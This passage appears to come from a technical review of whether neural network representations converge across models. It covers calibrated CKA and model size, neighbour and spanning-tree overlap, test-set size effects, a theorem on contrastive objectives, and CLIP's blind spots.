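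The table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models. A correlation of 1 means that CKA always rises with size.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only for Pythia, where raw CKA had grown faster than its chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibrated CKA still rose with model size in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is an open question.

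Their explanation has gaps too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this comparison, too few for a statistically significant trend. They predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before taking the highest score would preserve the trend for LLaMA-1, but it produced −0.88. The results also depend on how the vectors are prepared. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, replacing Huh and colleagues' preparation with plain scaling to length 1 changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the convergence of neighbours is less certain than Gröger and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 suggests.

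*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, concluding that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, and much less on the distances between them. It connects all the inputs in each representation by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap generally rose with model capacity, but the trend faded as linked inputs were also required to be similar distances apart in both models. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The new measure is therefore mostly the same as neighbour overlap with $k=1$.

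The number of test inputs also affects the score, and this matters more for blind spots. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on large test sets if $k$ stays the same. Shi and colleagues also found that, with $k=10$, the median overlap fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. They attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the comparison, since an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection. The overlap was still about 14 times the chance level, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in ten. The models agree mostly on coarse similarities, while a swapped caption differs from the original only in a fine detail.

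### What the objective determines in theory

Shi and colleagues also argue that the training objective determines which kinds of agreement two models can reliably reach. They prove this for a simplified world with a finite number of inputs, using two contrastive losses. One is InfoNCE, the kind of loss CLIP uses, and the other is the spectral contrastive loss. With enough data, both models learn the same underlying similarities but turn them into distances differently. If two inputs have a squared distance of $D$ in the first model, their squared distance in the second is

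$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a temperature. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order stays the same, so both models have the same nearest neighbours. Their proportions change, so CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

The objective causes this difference in CKA, but neither model has a blind spot. Any two inputs that are apart in one model are also apart in the other. The theorem assumes that both models reach the minimum of their loss, so it doesn't cover failures such as CLIP's confusion of swapped colours, which arise because training stops before reaching that minimum.

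It also doesn't seem to describe trained networks well. In simulations of the simplified world, the two kinds of model needed about 17 billion examples before nearly all model pairs ranked the distances among eight test inputs in the same order. In small image networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even on the nearest neighbours. Among existing vision and language models, a change of scale that preserves the order of distances explained almost none of the mismatch that remained after a straight-line fit, so their representations differ in which inputs are closer as well as how much closer.

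### Similarity between models that fail differently

The most relevant evidence would be similarity scores for models that differ in one of the failures but were trained on the same data. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) measures CKA layer by layer between text encoders trained with and without a next-token phase. As a control, it measures how much two masked models differ when they see the same data in the same order but have different random seeds, so any extra difference can be attributed to the next-token phase. However, these models are all encoders for tasks such as classifying medical texts, so the paper doesn't compare a masked model that writes poorly with a next-token model that writes well. The Ettin encoders and decoders do differ in that way, but the evidence for their differences comes from test scores, which don't measure how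 similar their representations are.

No one seems to have published a similarity score for CLIP and an image captioner, even for a matched pair such as CLIP\* and CapPa. The claim that these models differ on swapped captions despite having similar representations is therefore an inference from the general trend. The inference is plausible because their frozen encoders have similar accuracy on ImageNet, but Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations.

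The evidence for CLIP and DINOv2 is more direct because the studies by Huh and colleagues and by Ciernik and colleagues included both kinds of model. Their scores describe whole datasets, though, while the CLIP-blind pairs are exceptions that researchers selected because the two models disagree about how similar the images are. The models can therefore have a high average score and still disagree sharply on those pairs. Increasing the models' similarity doesn't necessarily remove the failure either, since making CLIP more like DINOv2 barely improved its accuracy on such pairs.
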